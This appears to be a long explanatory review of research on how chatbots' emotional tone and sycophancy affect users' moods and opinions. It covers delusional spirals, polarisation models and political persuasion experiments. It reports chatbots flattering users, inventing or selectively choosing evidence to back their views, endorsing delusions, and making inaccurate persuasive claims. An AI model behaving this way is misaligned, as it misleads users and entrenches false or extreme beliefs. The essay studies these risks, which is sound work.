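The screenshots are also short, averaging about five and a half turns, and often begin partway through a conversation, so a user who is angry in the first visible message may be responding to something the chatbot wrote earlier. Chu and colleagues conclude that users usually set the tone, because users' emotions spiked first for seven of the eight emotions. It is less clear who usually starts violent language and harassment. In the first four turns, the chatbots' messages first passed the threshold for violence 1,909 times, compared with 1,476 times for the users' messages.

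*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users, which avoided the problem of selective sharing. Caring was the second most common emotion in the chatbot's replies, while disapproval and disappointment were rare. A chatbot that responds to despair with care is not mirroring it, but one that rarely disapproves may also leave an angry user's version of events unchallenged. Because the users were simulated, the test cannot show how such replies affect a person's mood.

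### Newer models and longer trials

People do not always follow the chatbot's tone even as much as they did in the GPT-4 conversations. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, had visitors to a Danish science museum take turns with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to write 27 stories. The model's tone followed the visitors', but the visitors' tone showed no relation to the model's previous contribution, so there was no feedback loop.

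This result may reflect storytelling more than mood, since people can write a sad scene without being sad. When Fundal and colleagues replaced the visitors with a second language model, that model did follow the first one's tone, so simulated users may show contagion that real people would not. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found a similar imbalance in opinions, with people barely changing their views and the chatbots changing theirs more.

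Fundal and colleagues also report a "rubber-band effect". When the gap between a visitor's tone and the model's widened from the beginning to the middle of a session, it tended to narrow by the end, with a slope of −0.68. But random variation alone would produce a slope of −0.5, because an unusually wide gap in the middle makes the gap seem to widen before that point and narrow after it. The slope in the simulated conversations was −0.45. These figures are therefore weak evidence of a real rubber-band effect.

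Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers private conversations on a much larger scale. It describes 131,484 personal or emotional conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from a sample of about 4.5 million in April 2025. When a user sent at least six messages, the company compared the tone of the first three with the last three. On average, people ended slightly more positively than they began.

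An average could hide a split in which sad users became sadder and cheerful ones more cheerful. If those changes were large, their distribution would have two peaks. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) shows one peak near zero, with slightly more positive shifts than negative ones. This is good evidence against frequent, dramatic spirals within a single conversation. A milder split is still possible, because small declines among sad users and small gains among cheerful ones would merge into one peak. A graph of each user's change against their starting tone would show whether this happened.

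Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used another Claude model to judge the tone. In a standard three-way test, that model matched the accepted label for 68% of tweets, compared with 73% for the best available system. The analysis of tone left out role-play, and the study did not examine delusions or extreme use. Anthropic also notes that people may describe a problem first and discuss it in more neutral language later, which may also have happened in Heffner and colleagues' conversations.

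The clearest way to test how a chatbot's tone affects users is to vary it at random, which none of these comparisons did. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did so with 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to produce five versions, with tones from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed personal matters, and they recorded their mood immediately before and after each conversation.

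The warmer versions left people feeling 2.5 percentage points more positive than the colder ones did. This confirms that a chatbot's manner can change how people feel as well as how they write. But the warmer versions also used humour and claimed to have personal experiences, so emotional tone may not have caused the whole effect.

The lift from the warm versions shrank with repetition, by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points between the first session and the twentieth. After four weeks, emotional health did not differ detectably between people who had used the warm versions and those who had used the cold ones. But those who had used the warm versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. They might therefore have these conversations more often even as the benefit of each one shrinks.

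People who use chatbots very heavily may differ from the average participant. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a 2025 OpenAI study, reports that heavy users in a controlled trial were more likely to end with lower emotional well-being than they had at the start. The trial assigned people to voice or text but not to an amount of use, so unhappiness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more, rather than heavy use making them unhappy.

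The chatbot's persistence could also be higher than in the GPT-4 conversations. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers gave a model from Google's Gemma family impossible puzzles and repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong. Its replies became increasingly frustrated, and in one version of the test, 77% of them scored at least 5 on the researchers' frustration scale by the eighth turn. The frustration grew much less when the researchers hid the model's earlier replies from it, which suggests that those replies were making the later ones more frustrated. If a chatbot's persistence rose from 0.18 to more than about 0.85 and the other three coefficients stayed the same, a mood in the conversation could sustain itself. The Gemma experiment tested only the chatbot's half of the loop, because it did not include a user whose mood could respond.

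*DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported "delusional spirals" with chatbots, often involving conspiracies, romance or a belief that the AI had become conscious. When the researchers gave these conversation histories to current chatbots, the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. These cases involve beliefs and attachment as much as mood, and they can't show how common such spirals are, because the 18 people were selected for having reported one. But a few users could have a loop gain much higher than the average of 0.55, especially in conversations far longer than five minutes.

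For everyone else, the chatbot's positive lean may matter more than its mirroring. Mirroring affects how long a mood lasts, and the lean affects the level it returns to. This lean may be smaller in some newer models. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations written by language models were more positive than human chat, though those written by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came closest to the human pattern. A chatbot that mirrored as much as GPT-4 but had no positive lean would do less to improve an unhappy user's mood.

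These studies suggest that one-sided or fading influence is more common than runaway feedback, but none estimated all four coefficients for a model released in 2026.

### From the private chat to other people

A mood can spread from a chatbot through a population only if it outlasts the conversation. *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) tested whether the way people treat a chatbot affects what they write to a person afterwards. The participants, American employees with supervisory responsibilities, used GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill. They then asked GPT-4o for advice on whether the company should warn its customers.

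Bernays and colleagues told one group to praise the chatbot and say it should be proud of its work, a second to blame it and say it should be ashamed, a third to express anger and a fourth to stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email, without AI help, to a fictional subordinate called Jamie, who had admitted to forgetting an important product test. Two raters who did not know the writers' groups scored 151 emails from 1 to 5.

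| Rating of the email | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The differences are fairly large, at about a point on a five-point scale, and they remained when Bernays and colleagues allowed for the length of the emails. To exclude people who had used AI to write their emails, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", which participants would not see but might paste into a chatbot. They then removed the 19 emails that contained the word.

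However, all the reported differences are between people who blamed the chatbot and people who praised it. Without a difference from the neutral group, we cannot tell whether blaming the chatbot made people harsher or praising it made them kinder. If praising it made them kinder, polite use of chatbots would improve the tone of people's emails and ordinary use would do no harm.

The results for anger also don't fit well with an explanation based on mood. If bad feeling carried over from the chat, people who had been venting anger should have written harsher emails too, but Bernays and colleagues report no such difference. Practice may explain the pattern better. People in the blame group had just spent several messages telling an assistant that its work was shameful when they had to answer an assistant whose work had fallen short. They may have reused that way of talking without feeling any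 worse.

Above all, the researchers assigned the emotions, so participants did not catch anger or pride from the chatbot, and many may have been acting. The experiment therefore tests whether the manner people adopt towards a chatbot carries over to a colleague, which is only the last step in how a chatbot's mood might reach other people. It could not show whether the email changed its reader's mood, because Jamie, the recipient, did not exist.

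To test whether a mood passes from a chatbot to a user and then to other people, researchers could randomly vary the chatbot's tone, let users respond as they like and then have them email real people. They would need to measure both the users' and the recipients' moods, and include a neutral chatbot for comparison. Delaying the email by an hour or a day would also matter, because Jamie wrote shortly after the chat and moods can fade within minutes.

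## Can private chats split people who never talk to one another?

Private chats can divide users who have never met, because they all talk to the same chatbot and its tendencies are the same with everyone. Those tendencies can also make users more alike. The chatbot is the only thing these users share. In a group chat, every message changes what everyone else reads, but in private chats one user's anger has no effect on another's conversation, and the number of users doesn't change how they behave.

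### Mirroring and a built-in tone

An invented model, not fitted to any data, shows how both can happen. Let $v$ be a user's mood, from negative to positive, and suppose the chatbot replies with a mood of $mv+g$. The number $m$ is the amount of mirroring, and $g$ is a built-in tone that is the same for every user. The user's mood then changes according to

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\beta(mv+g)-\gamma v-\kappa v^3=(\beta m-\gamma)v+\beta g-\kappa v^3$$

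Here $\beta$ is how strongly the user responds to the chatbot, $\gamma$ is the rate at which moods fade, and $\kappa$ limits how extreme they become. The table uses $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$.

| Mirroring $m$ | Built-in tone $g$ | Lasting moods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.55 and −0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | +0.59 and −0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | +0.64 |

When $m$ is below 0.5, moods fade faster than the chatbot can sustain them, and everyone returns to the same resting mood. When $m$ is 0.8 and the chatbot has no tone of its own, users split into two groups according to their starting mood. If 70 out of 100 users start slightly cheerful and 30 start slightly gloomy, the cheerful ones end at +0.55 and the gloomy ones at −0.55.

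The equation has the same form as the opinion equation in Schweitzer and colleagues' model, so the same condition determines whether two states are stable. With $m=0.8$, both moods last only if the built-in tone is weaker than

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.3\times\sqrt{\frac{0.3}{3}}\approx 0.063$$

Users of a slightly cheerful chatbot therefore all settle into a good mood, even though it mirrors them strongly. If a company makes its chatbot more cheerful for long enough to lift the gloomy users into a good mood, everyone stays near +0.55 even after the company reverses the change.

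The built-in tone of real chatbots may be well above this limit. On a scale from −1 to +1, the formula that Heffner and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 conversations becomes $0.59v+0.37$, which puts the built-in tone at 0.37. Even if a chatbot mirrored its users completely ($m=1$), a built-in tone above about 0.14 would leave only one resting mood. The comparison is rough because the other three numbers are invented, but the measured loop gain of about 0.55 also suggests a single resting mood.

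Even without runaway feedback, a company could still split its users by offering chatbots with different personas. With $m$ at 0.4, people who chose a cheerful persona (tone +0.1) would settle at +0.39, and people who chose a bitter one (tone −0.1) would settle at −0.39.

### Matching a mood and agreeing with a view

Suppose someone writes, "I'm furious that the council is closing the library." A chatbot can mirror the anger without taking a side on the closure, or it can calmly agree that the closure is a mistake. Sycophancy, in the sense of agreement, involves the second kind of reply.

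*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a language model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, such as telling the user "You are fantastic". *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) describes agreement as adopting the user's position, and praise as how positively the model evaluates that position or the person who holds it. Praise also differs from mirroring the user's mood, since a chatbot can cheerfully praise a miserable user.

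Agreement can have its own feedback loop. Suppose the chatbot answers an opinion $x$ with $sx+b$, where $s$ is the amount of agreement and $b$ is a built-in position, and opinions follow the same equation as moods. The next table combines the two loops. The cheerful chatbot has $m=0.4$ and $g=0.1$, and the one that mirrors moods strongly has $m=0.8$ and $g=0$. Strong agreement is $s=0.8$ and weak agreement is $s=0.4$, with $b=0$ in every case.

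| Chatbot | Lasting moods | Lasting opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, agrees strongly | +0.39 | +0.55 and −0.55 |
| Cheerful, agrees weakly | +0.39 | 0 |
| Mirrors moods strongly, agrees weakly | +0.55 and −0.55 | 0 |
| Mirrors moods strongly, agrees strongly | +0.55 and −0.55 | +0.55 and −0.55 |

The first chatbot makes everyone cheerful while it pushes their opinions apart. Supporters and opponents of the library would both leave in a good mood and more convinced of their own position. A study that tracked only the emotional tone of these conversations would find them becoming more alike.

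Schweitzer and colleagues' model ties opinion to emotion and has no term for agreement, so it can't represent a chatbot splitting people by agreeing with each of them in private. It makes the same prediction for a cheerful chatbot that agrees with everyone as for an equally cheerful one that argues with everyone. If the agreeable chatbot were calm, the model would predict that opinions drift back to neutral.

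### Users who treat agreement as evidence

Several published models cover chatbots' agreement with users but leave out emotion. Most are about delusional spiralling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone confident of an outlandish belief. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence as she understands it.

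The user wants to know whether, for example, a vaccine is safe, and starts out 50% sure that it is. In each round she says either that it is safe or that it isn't, choosing at random according to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that it is safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. With probability $\pi$, it gives whichever answer best supports the view she has just expressed, inventing the evidence if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user assumes that every reply is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

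Each reply multiplies the odds the user gives to the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One supportive reply takes her from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice the same view and receive more support for it. A second takes her to 69% and a third to 77%. Once one side is ahead by 12 replies, she is more than 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral if the belief is false.

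The chatbot is not programmed to persuade the user of either view. Yet when it always flatters ($\pi=1$), half of the simulated users become convinced of the falsehood and about half become convinced of the truth. The opinion a user voices first only partly determines the outcome, although Chandra and colleagues write that the outcome depends on it. Under the model's rules, a one-reply lead for either view gives about a 74% chance that the user ends up convinced of it, and a three-reply lead gives a 97% chance.

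The model also has a threshold for bistability, which follows from the published settings. If $p$ is the user's belief in the truth, the chance that the next reply supports the truth is

$$\pi p+0.6(1-\pi)$$

For someone almost certain of the falsehood, $p$ is close to 0 and the chance is $0.6(1-\pi)$. This is below one half when $\pi$ exceeds 1/6, and above that level a false belief tends to sustain itself. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the sycophancy of several leading models at 50–70%. In their simulations of 10,000 conversations at each level, spirals were already more common at $\pi=0.1$ than with an impartial chatbot, because a user can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood by chance, even when the error would later tend to correct itself.

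The facts pull everyone the same way, like the built-in tone in the earlier illustration. If the facts were evenly balanced, the chance that the next reply supports a given view would be $0.5+\pi(p-0.5)$, where $p$ is now the user's belief in that view. Any sycophancy would then push users away from 50%, in both directions. The model therefore suggests that a flattering chatbot would split people most easily on questions the evidence does not settle.

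### Honest chatbots and wary users

In the first of two remedies that Chandra and colleagues tested, the chatbot could report only true facts but could still choose which ones. Spirals became rarer, but they were still more common with sycophancy than without it. When the chatbot has two facts to choose from, both support the truth 36% of the time. The rest of the time, it can give a user who voices the false view a fact that supports it. By the same reasoning as before, the false belief becomes self-sustaining when $\pi$ exceeds about 0.42 instead of 0.17. A larger supply of facts would weaken this protection, because ten facts would all support the truth only 0.6% of the time.

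The second remedy was to make users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies, and they did much better. When the chatbot could invent evidence, they still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot if $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, but at higher levels the flattery became easy to detect. A factual chatbot misled them more often than one that could invent evidence, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

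Actual users may discount flattery better than this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how much to invest and whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic had no detectable effect on the gap.

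Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, so sycophancy weakens convergence only when there is more of it than they are used to. This fits their finding that the ordinary chatbot brought frequent AI users closer together than it did infrequent users. The chatbot also gave both sides useful information, and the gap between them narrowed more when it stated more facts. In terms of the earlier illustration, the chatbot had a built-in position as well as a tendency to agree.

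The experiment also gives some evidence on tone. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap between the two sides was wider when the chatbot agreed more or gave a larger share of supporting arguments. Flattery had no detectable additional association with the gap for that chatbot, but it did for the more sycophantic one. The conversations compared also differed in other ways, and Conlon and Schwardmann rated flattery rather than emotion. A three-minute conversation about a new decision is also a weak test of a loop that might build up over weeks of returning to the same belief.

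### Sycophancy that adapts

Chandra and colleagues keep the chatbot's sycophancy fixed. According to Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti's *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Paul Gallacher's 2026 preprint, *When Sycophancy Becomes Endogenous*, lets sycophancy change with the user's satisfaction. In his model, a pleased user makes the chatbot more sycophantic, which speeds up the spiral, and sycophancy can emerge from the interaction itself.

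Below Chandra and colleagues' threshold, at $\pi=0.1$, a user who is nearly certain of a falsehood tends to drift back towards the truth. If her satisfaction raises $\pi$ to 0.2, the false belief starts to sustain itself. Users who start on opposite sides could become polarised by each training their own chatbot in this way. But Gallacher's model, as Ghosh and colleagues describe it, concerns a user and a chatbot with no outside influence, so it does not predict what contact between users would do.

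Adaptation could also link people who never meet. Chandra and colleagues attribute sycophancy partly to training on user feedback, because people reward replies they find agreeable. If a company pools that feedback, satisfied users make the chatbot more agreeable for everyone else. The pooled feedback would spread sycophancy rather than an opinion, so supporters and opponents of the library could each strengthen the loop that pushes the other side further away.

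### A belief with two resting points

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a single user with an equation much closer to the illustration above. The user's belief, $H$, is the logarithm of the odds of a delusional view against an objective one, so 0 means undecided. Without a chatbot, the user drifts towards the delusional view at a rate $r_1$ and towards the objective one at a rate $r_2$. When both rates equal $r$ and the chatbot supplies no outside information, the equation becomes

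$$\frac{dH}{dt}=aH-2r\sinh H$$

The term $aH$ is the feedback. Its strength, $a$, is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how susceptible the user is to flattery, so there is no feedback if either is zero. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision. Near $H=0$, $\sinh H$ is almost equal to $H$, so indecision becomes unstable when $a$ exceeds $2r$.

With $r=0.5$, the threshold is 1. At $a=1.5$, users settle at about 84% confidence in whichever view they leaned towards at first. The runaway therefore polarises users who start on different sides, as strong mirroring does in the illustration. Ghosh and colleagues describe the echo as mirroring the user's sentiments, but $H$ measures belief. Their equation therefore represents agreement and cannot show whether matching the user's mood would have the same effect.

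If everyone leans the same way, the result can be shared error instead of polarisation. Suppose that $r_1$ is 0.6 and $r_2$ is 0.4 for everyone, so that people without a chatbot would settle at 60% confidence in the delusional view. At $a=1.5$, every user ends up about 90% confident of the falsehood, wherever they started. People who began with the objective view can keep it only if $a$ exceeds about 1.68, so stronger feedback would preserve disagreement.

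### What these models leave out

In both the illustration and these models, the chatbot responds to what the user has just expressed. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's own earlier messages may matter more. They analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people with apparent delusions, many of them from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

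Mehta and colleagues then estimated how delusional messages affected the chance of later ones. A model with influence in both directions fitted much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong at first but halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user took 0.8 turns to halve. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took 2.5 turns to halve and was, on average, the largest of the four influences.

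Such persistence makes a runaway easier. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier illustration carries over half of its previous tone and adds $mv+g$ each time. With a steady user, its tone settles at twice $mv+g$. A chatbot with $m=0.4$ then has the same effect as one with $m=0.8$ and no memory, so users with opposite moods can move further apart. However, the effect of its built-in tone also doubles, which favours all users ending up in the same mood.

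We can't tell from the logs whether chatbots split a wider population. The sample includes only people with apparent delusions, so it leaves out people whom a chatbot left unmoved or pushed towards the truth. Mehta and colleagues also didn't vary the chatbots' behaviour, which would have been unethical, so something outside the conversation could have affected both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

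### When users also talk to one another

Most people who use chatbots also talk to friends and colleagues. Two users of the agreeable chatbot in the second table might hold opinions of +0.55 and −0.55, with each also moving towards the other's opinion at a rate $J$ times the distance between them. Their split is stable only if $J$ is below 0.1. With more contact, the slightest imbalance brings both users to +0.55 or both to −0.55, so they agree but their opinions are as extreme as before. If each user talks only to people who already agree with them, contact has no effect and the two camps remain.

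In Ghosh and colleagues' network model, each user has the feedback loop from the single-user model and also moves towards the beliefs of their contacts. The researchers assume that conformity is strong enough to keep everyone close to the average, so the model predicts a shared error instead of two camps. The simulated users stay wrong until a few well-connected "teachers", who ignore their contacts and steadily move towards the truth, bring the others with them. If the teachers start out wrong enough, a few who learn quickly work better than many who learn slowly.

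The settings that Ghosh and colleagues list for their main simulation do not produce the trap they describe. The trap requires two stable beliefs, which exist only if $a^2$ exceeds $4r_1r_2$. With $a=1$, $r_1=0.8$ and $r_2=0.4$, $a^2$ is 1 and $4r_1r_2$ is 1.28, so even an isolated user has only one resting belief, at about 77% confidence in the delusional view. The shared error in that simulation therefore comes from a leaning that Ghosh and colleagues gave every user, and does not require contact between users.

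In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) models what happens when a user from Chandra and colleagues' model then talks honestly to someone who has not used the chatbot. After ten rounds with a user whose chatbot always flattered, the listener's belief differed by about 10% from what it would have been if the chatbot had been impartial. Users who knew about sycophancy almost never became deluded, but their effect on the listener was still 85–95% as large as that of users who did not know. Konigsberg concludes that users' wariness does not protect the people they talk to.

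Part of this effect may reflect missing knowledge rather than a false belief. With Chandra and colleagues' settings, a listener who starts out 50% confident of the truth and hears ten reports from someone certain of it reaches about 65% on average. The average stays at 50% if the speakers are completely undecided, or if half are certain of the truth and half are certain of the falsehood. These two cases can therefore look the same when compared with an impartial chatbot, although only the second would spread a split to other people.

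A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer could bring their opinions closer together. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (2025) adds a shared AI source to a bounded-confidence model, in which people are influenced only by opinions close to their own. When everyone always took the AI's opinion into account, polarisation disappeared. When people considered it only if it was close enough to their own, separate clusters of opinion mostly returned. A sycophantic chatbot would stay close enough to each person's opinion to be considered, but it would do this by giving people different answers.

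## Do emotional or agreeable chatbots change political opinions?

Chatbots can shift political opinions within minutes, but in the largest experiments they did so mainly by supplying claims and evidence. Chatbots that agree with their users can also make opinions more extreme, again mostly through the facts they select. Whether emotional tone matters is less clear, because the experiments that changed a chatbot's manner also changed its arguments.

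### Facts, stories and tailored messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

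Each chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinions by 8.3 points, while an instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. No other instruction, including the one to use storytelling, beat the simplest by more than 1.4 points. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, both did worse than the simplest instruction.

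The most persuasive conversations contained the most claims. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, since the instruction to use facts also reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. However, telling a chatbot to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

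Tailoring the argument to the user added only 0.43 points on average, even when the chatbot knew the person's initial view, reasons for it and demographic details. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Mirroring is also a kind of tailoring, but these experiments adapted the argument to the person, not the emotional tone.

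Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. The message still had about 70% of the conversation's effect, so most of this persuasion would be possible in a shared feed, where people read a chatbot's text without replying to it.

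### Chatbots that campaigned for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that candidate preference shifted by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, perhaps because people had weaker views on it than on the candidates.

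Lin and colleagues had two language models rate each conversation for 27 persuasion strategies, including telling stories, provoking anger and arousing enthusiasm. Factual information was among the best predictors of persuasion. Vargiu and Nai report that emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive.

The Canadian and Polish experiments tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots to avoid them and use analogies and metaphors instead. In Canada, the ordinary chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the version without facts. But removing facts made no significant difference to vote choice in Poland, or in Canada when the chatbot supported Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney, so the advantage of facts was less consistent for votes than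 the overall results suggest.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who told stories may have differed from those who used facts.

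In the same study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points soon after the conversations to 1.9 points five to ten months later. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

This decline also bears on whether opinions are bistable. Immediately after talking to the AI, 48% of people who had opposed the position it argued for supported it. In Schweitzer and colleagues' model, most people who cross the neutral point during a heated discussion keep moving towards the new camp. If many of these participants had done so, the average effect should have declined less. Either their everyday surroundings were too calm to sustain a new opinion, or their opinions do not have the two stable positions described in the model.

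### Why emotional appeals may have looked weak

These results do not mean that emotion has little effect on opinion. Lin and colleagues told their American chatbots to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based", so a rare burst of anger from one is poor evidence of how a consistently furious chatbot would affect opinion. The raters also identified the strategies after the conversations had taken place. A chatbot might have turned to emotional appeals when a user resisted its arguments, which would make the appeals look ineffective.

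Nature Asia reports that participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. This may have made them more suspicious of emotional appeals than of statistics. Someone who reads an angry post in a feed may not get that warning.

Facts can be moving. In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to give people concrete information about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. Participants rated the AI higher than professional fundraisers for emotional activation, and gave more money after talking to it. They might have rated it highly because it impressed them in general, but the ratings suggest that a conversation full of facts can also be emotional.

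Another experiment in the same study limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. This cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. People's ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100, their ratings of how understood they felt fell by 6.8, and their enjoyment of the conversation fell by 6.4. Although the limits changed more than the amount of information, the loss of information probably explains most of the fall in persuasion, since the number of claims also predicted which groups of human persuaders did better.

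### What an average effect can hide

Persuasion experiments usually report how far people moved, on average, towards the position the chatbot defended. That average does not show whether opinions polarised. In an invented example, half of a population starts at 30 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy and the other half at 70.

| What happens | Opponents | Supporters | Average change | Gap between groups |
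|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 70 | – | 40 |
| Everyone moves up equally | 35 | 75 | +5 | 40 |
| Opponents move up more | 38 | 72 | +5 | 34 |
| Each group moves the way it leans, supporters further | 28 | 82 | +5 | 54 |
| Each group moves equally the way it leans | 24 | 76 | 0 | 52 |

An average effect of 5 points can leave the gap unchanged, narrow it or widen it. In the last row, the gap grows by 12 points although the average does not change.

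Moving everyone's opinion in one direction resembles the constant push, $\alpha_0$, in Schweitzer and colleagues' opinion equation, while moving each person further in the direction they already lean resembles a positive $\alpha_1$.

Chatbots with a fixed political bias can shift users' opinions toward that bias. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans used an ordinary, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties who used a biased version tended to move toward its position. One task covered obscure subjects on which few people had firm views, such as covenant marriage, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. Such influence would move the whole population without necessarily dividing it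 if everyone used the same biased chatbot, but it would drive the parties apart if Democrats chose the liberal version and Republicans the conservative one.

Lin and colleagues' results fit the third row of the table better, because the chatbots moved opponents more than supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that people who talked to a chatbot supporting their own candidate became only slightly more favourable towards that candidate. The two sides would end up closer together if everyone talked to the same campaigning chatbot, but slightly further apart if people talked only to a chatbot from their own side.

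Talking to a chatbot that backed their preferred candidate also made people more likely to say they would vote, by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 points among Trump supporters. The chatbots were instructed to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but had no significant effect on their turnout. Partisan chatbots could therefore make committed supporters more active without making their opinions much more extreme.

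### Chatbots that agree or disagree with the user

Unlike a campaigning chatbot, a sycophantic one could push users in opposite directions by agreeing with each of them.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreeable chatbots change political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The chatbot was told to validate the first group's views and question the second group's, and it had no special instructions for the third. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

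*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points, while a questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. If extremity means distance from the midpoint of the scale, and the effect is the same on both sides, the validating chatbot would widen the gap between supporters and opponents by about 5.4 points without changing the average opinion of an evenly divided group. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, so the result applies more to chatbots instructed to agree than to chatbots used as supplied.

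The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third separated the effects of validation and one-sided information by telling some chatbots to use facts and others not to. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no detectable difference between the two groups. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

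This is probably the most useful of these results for separating the effect of feeling from that of persuasion. A pleasant, affirming conversation did not detectably move people further in the direction they already leaned unless the chatbot also gave them facts that favoured their side. However, enjoyment is only one feeling, and it is usually calmer than outrage. The chatbots that gave no facts also argued a different case from the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tone.

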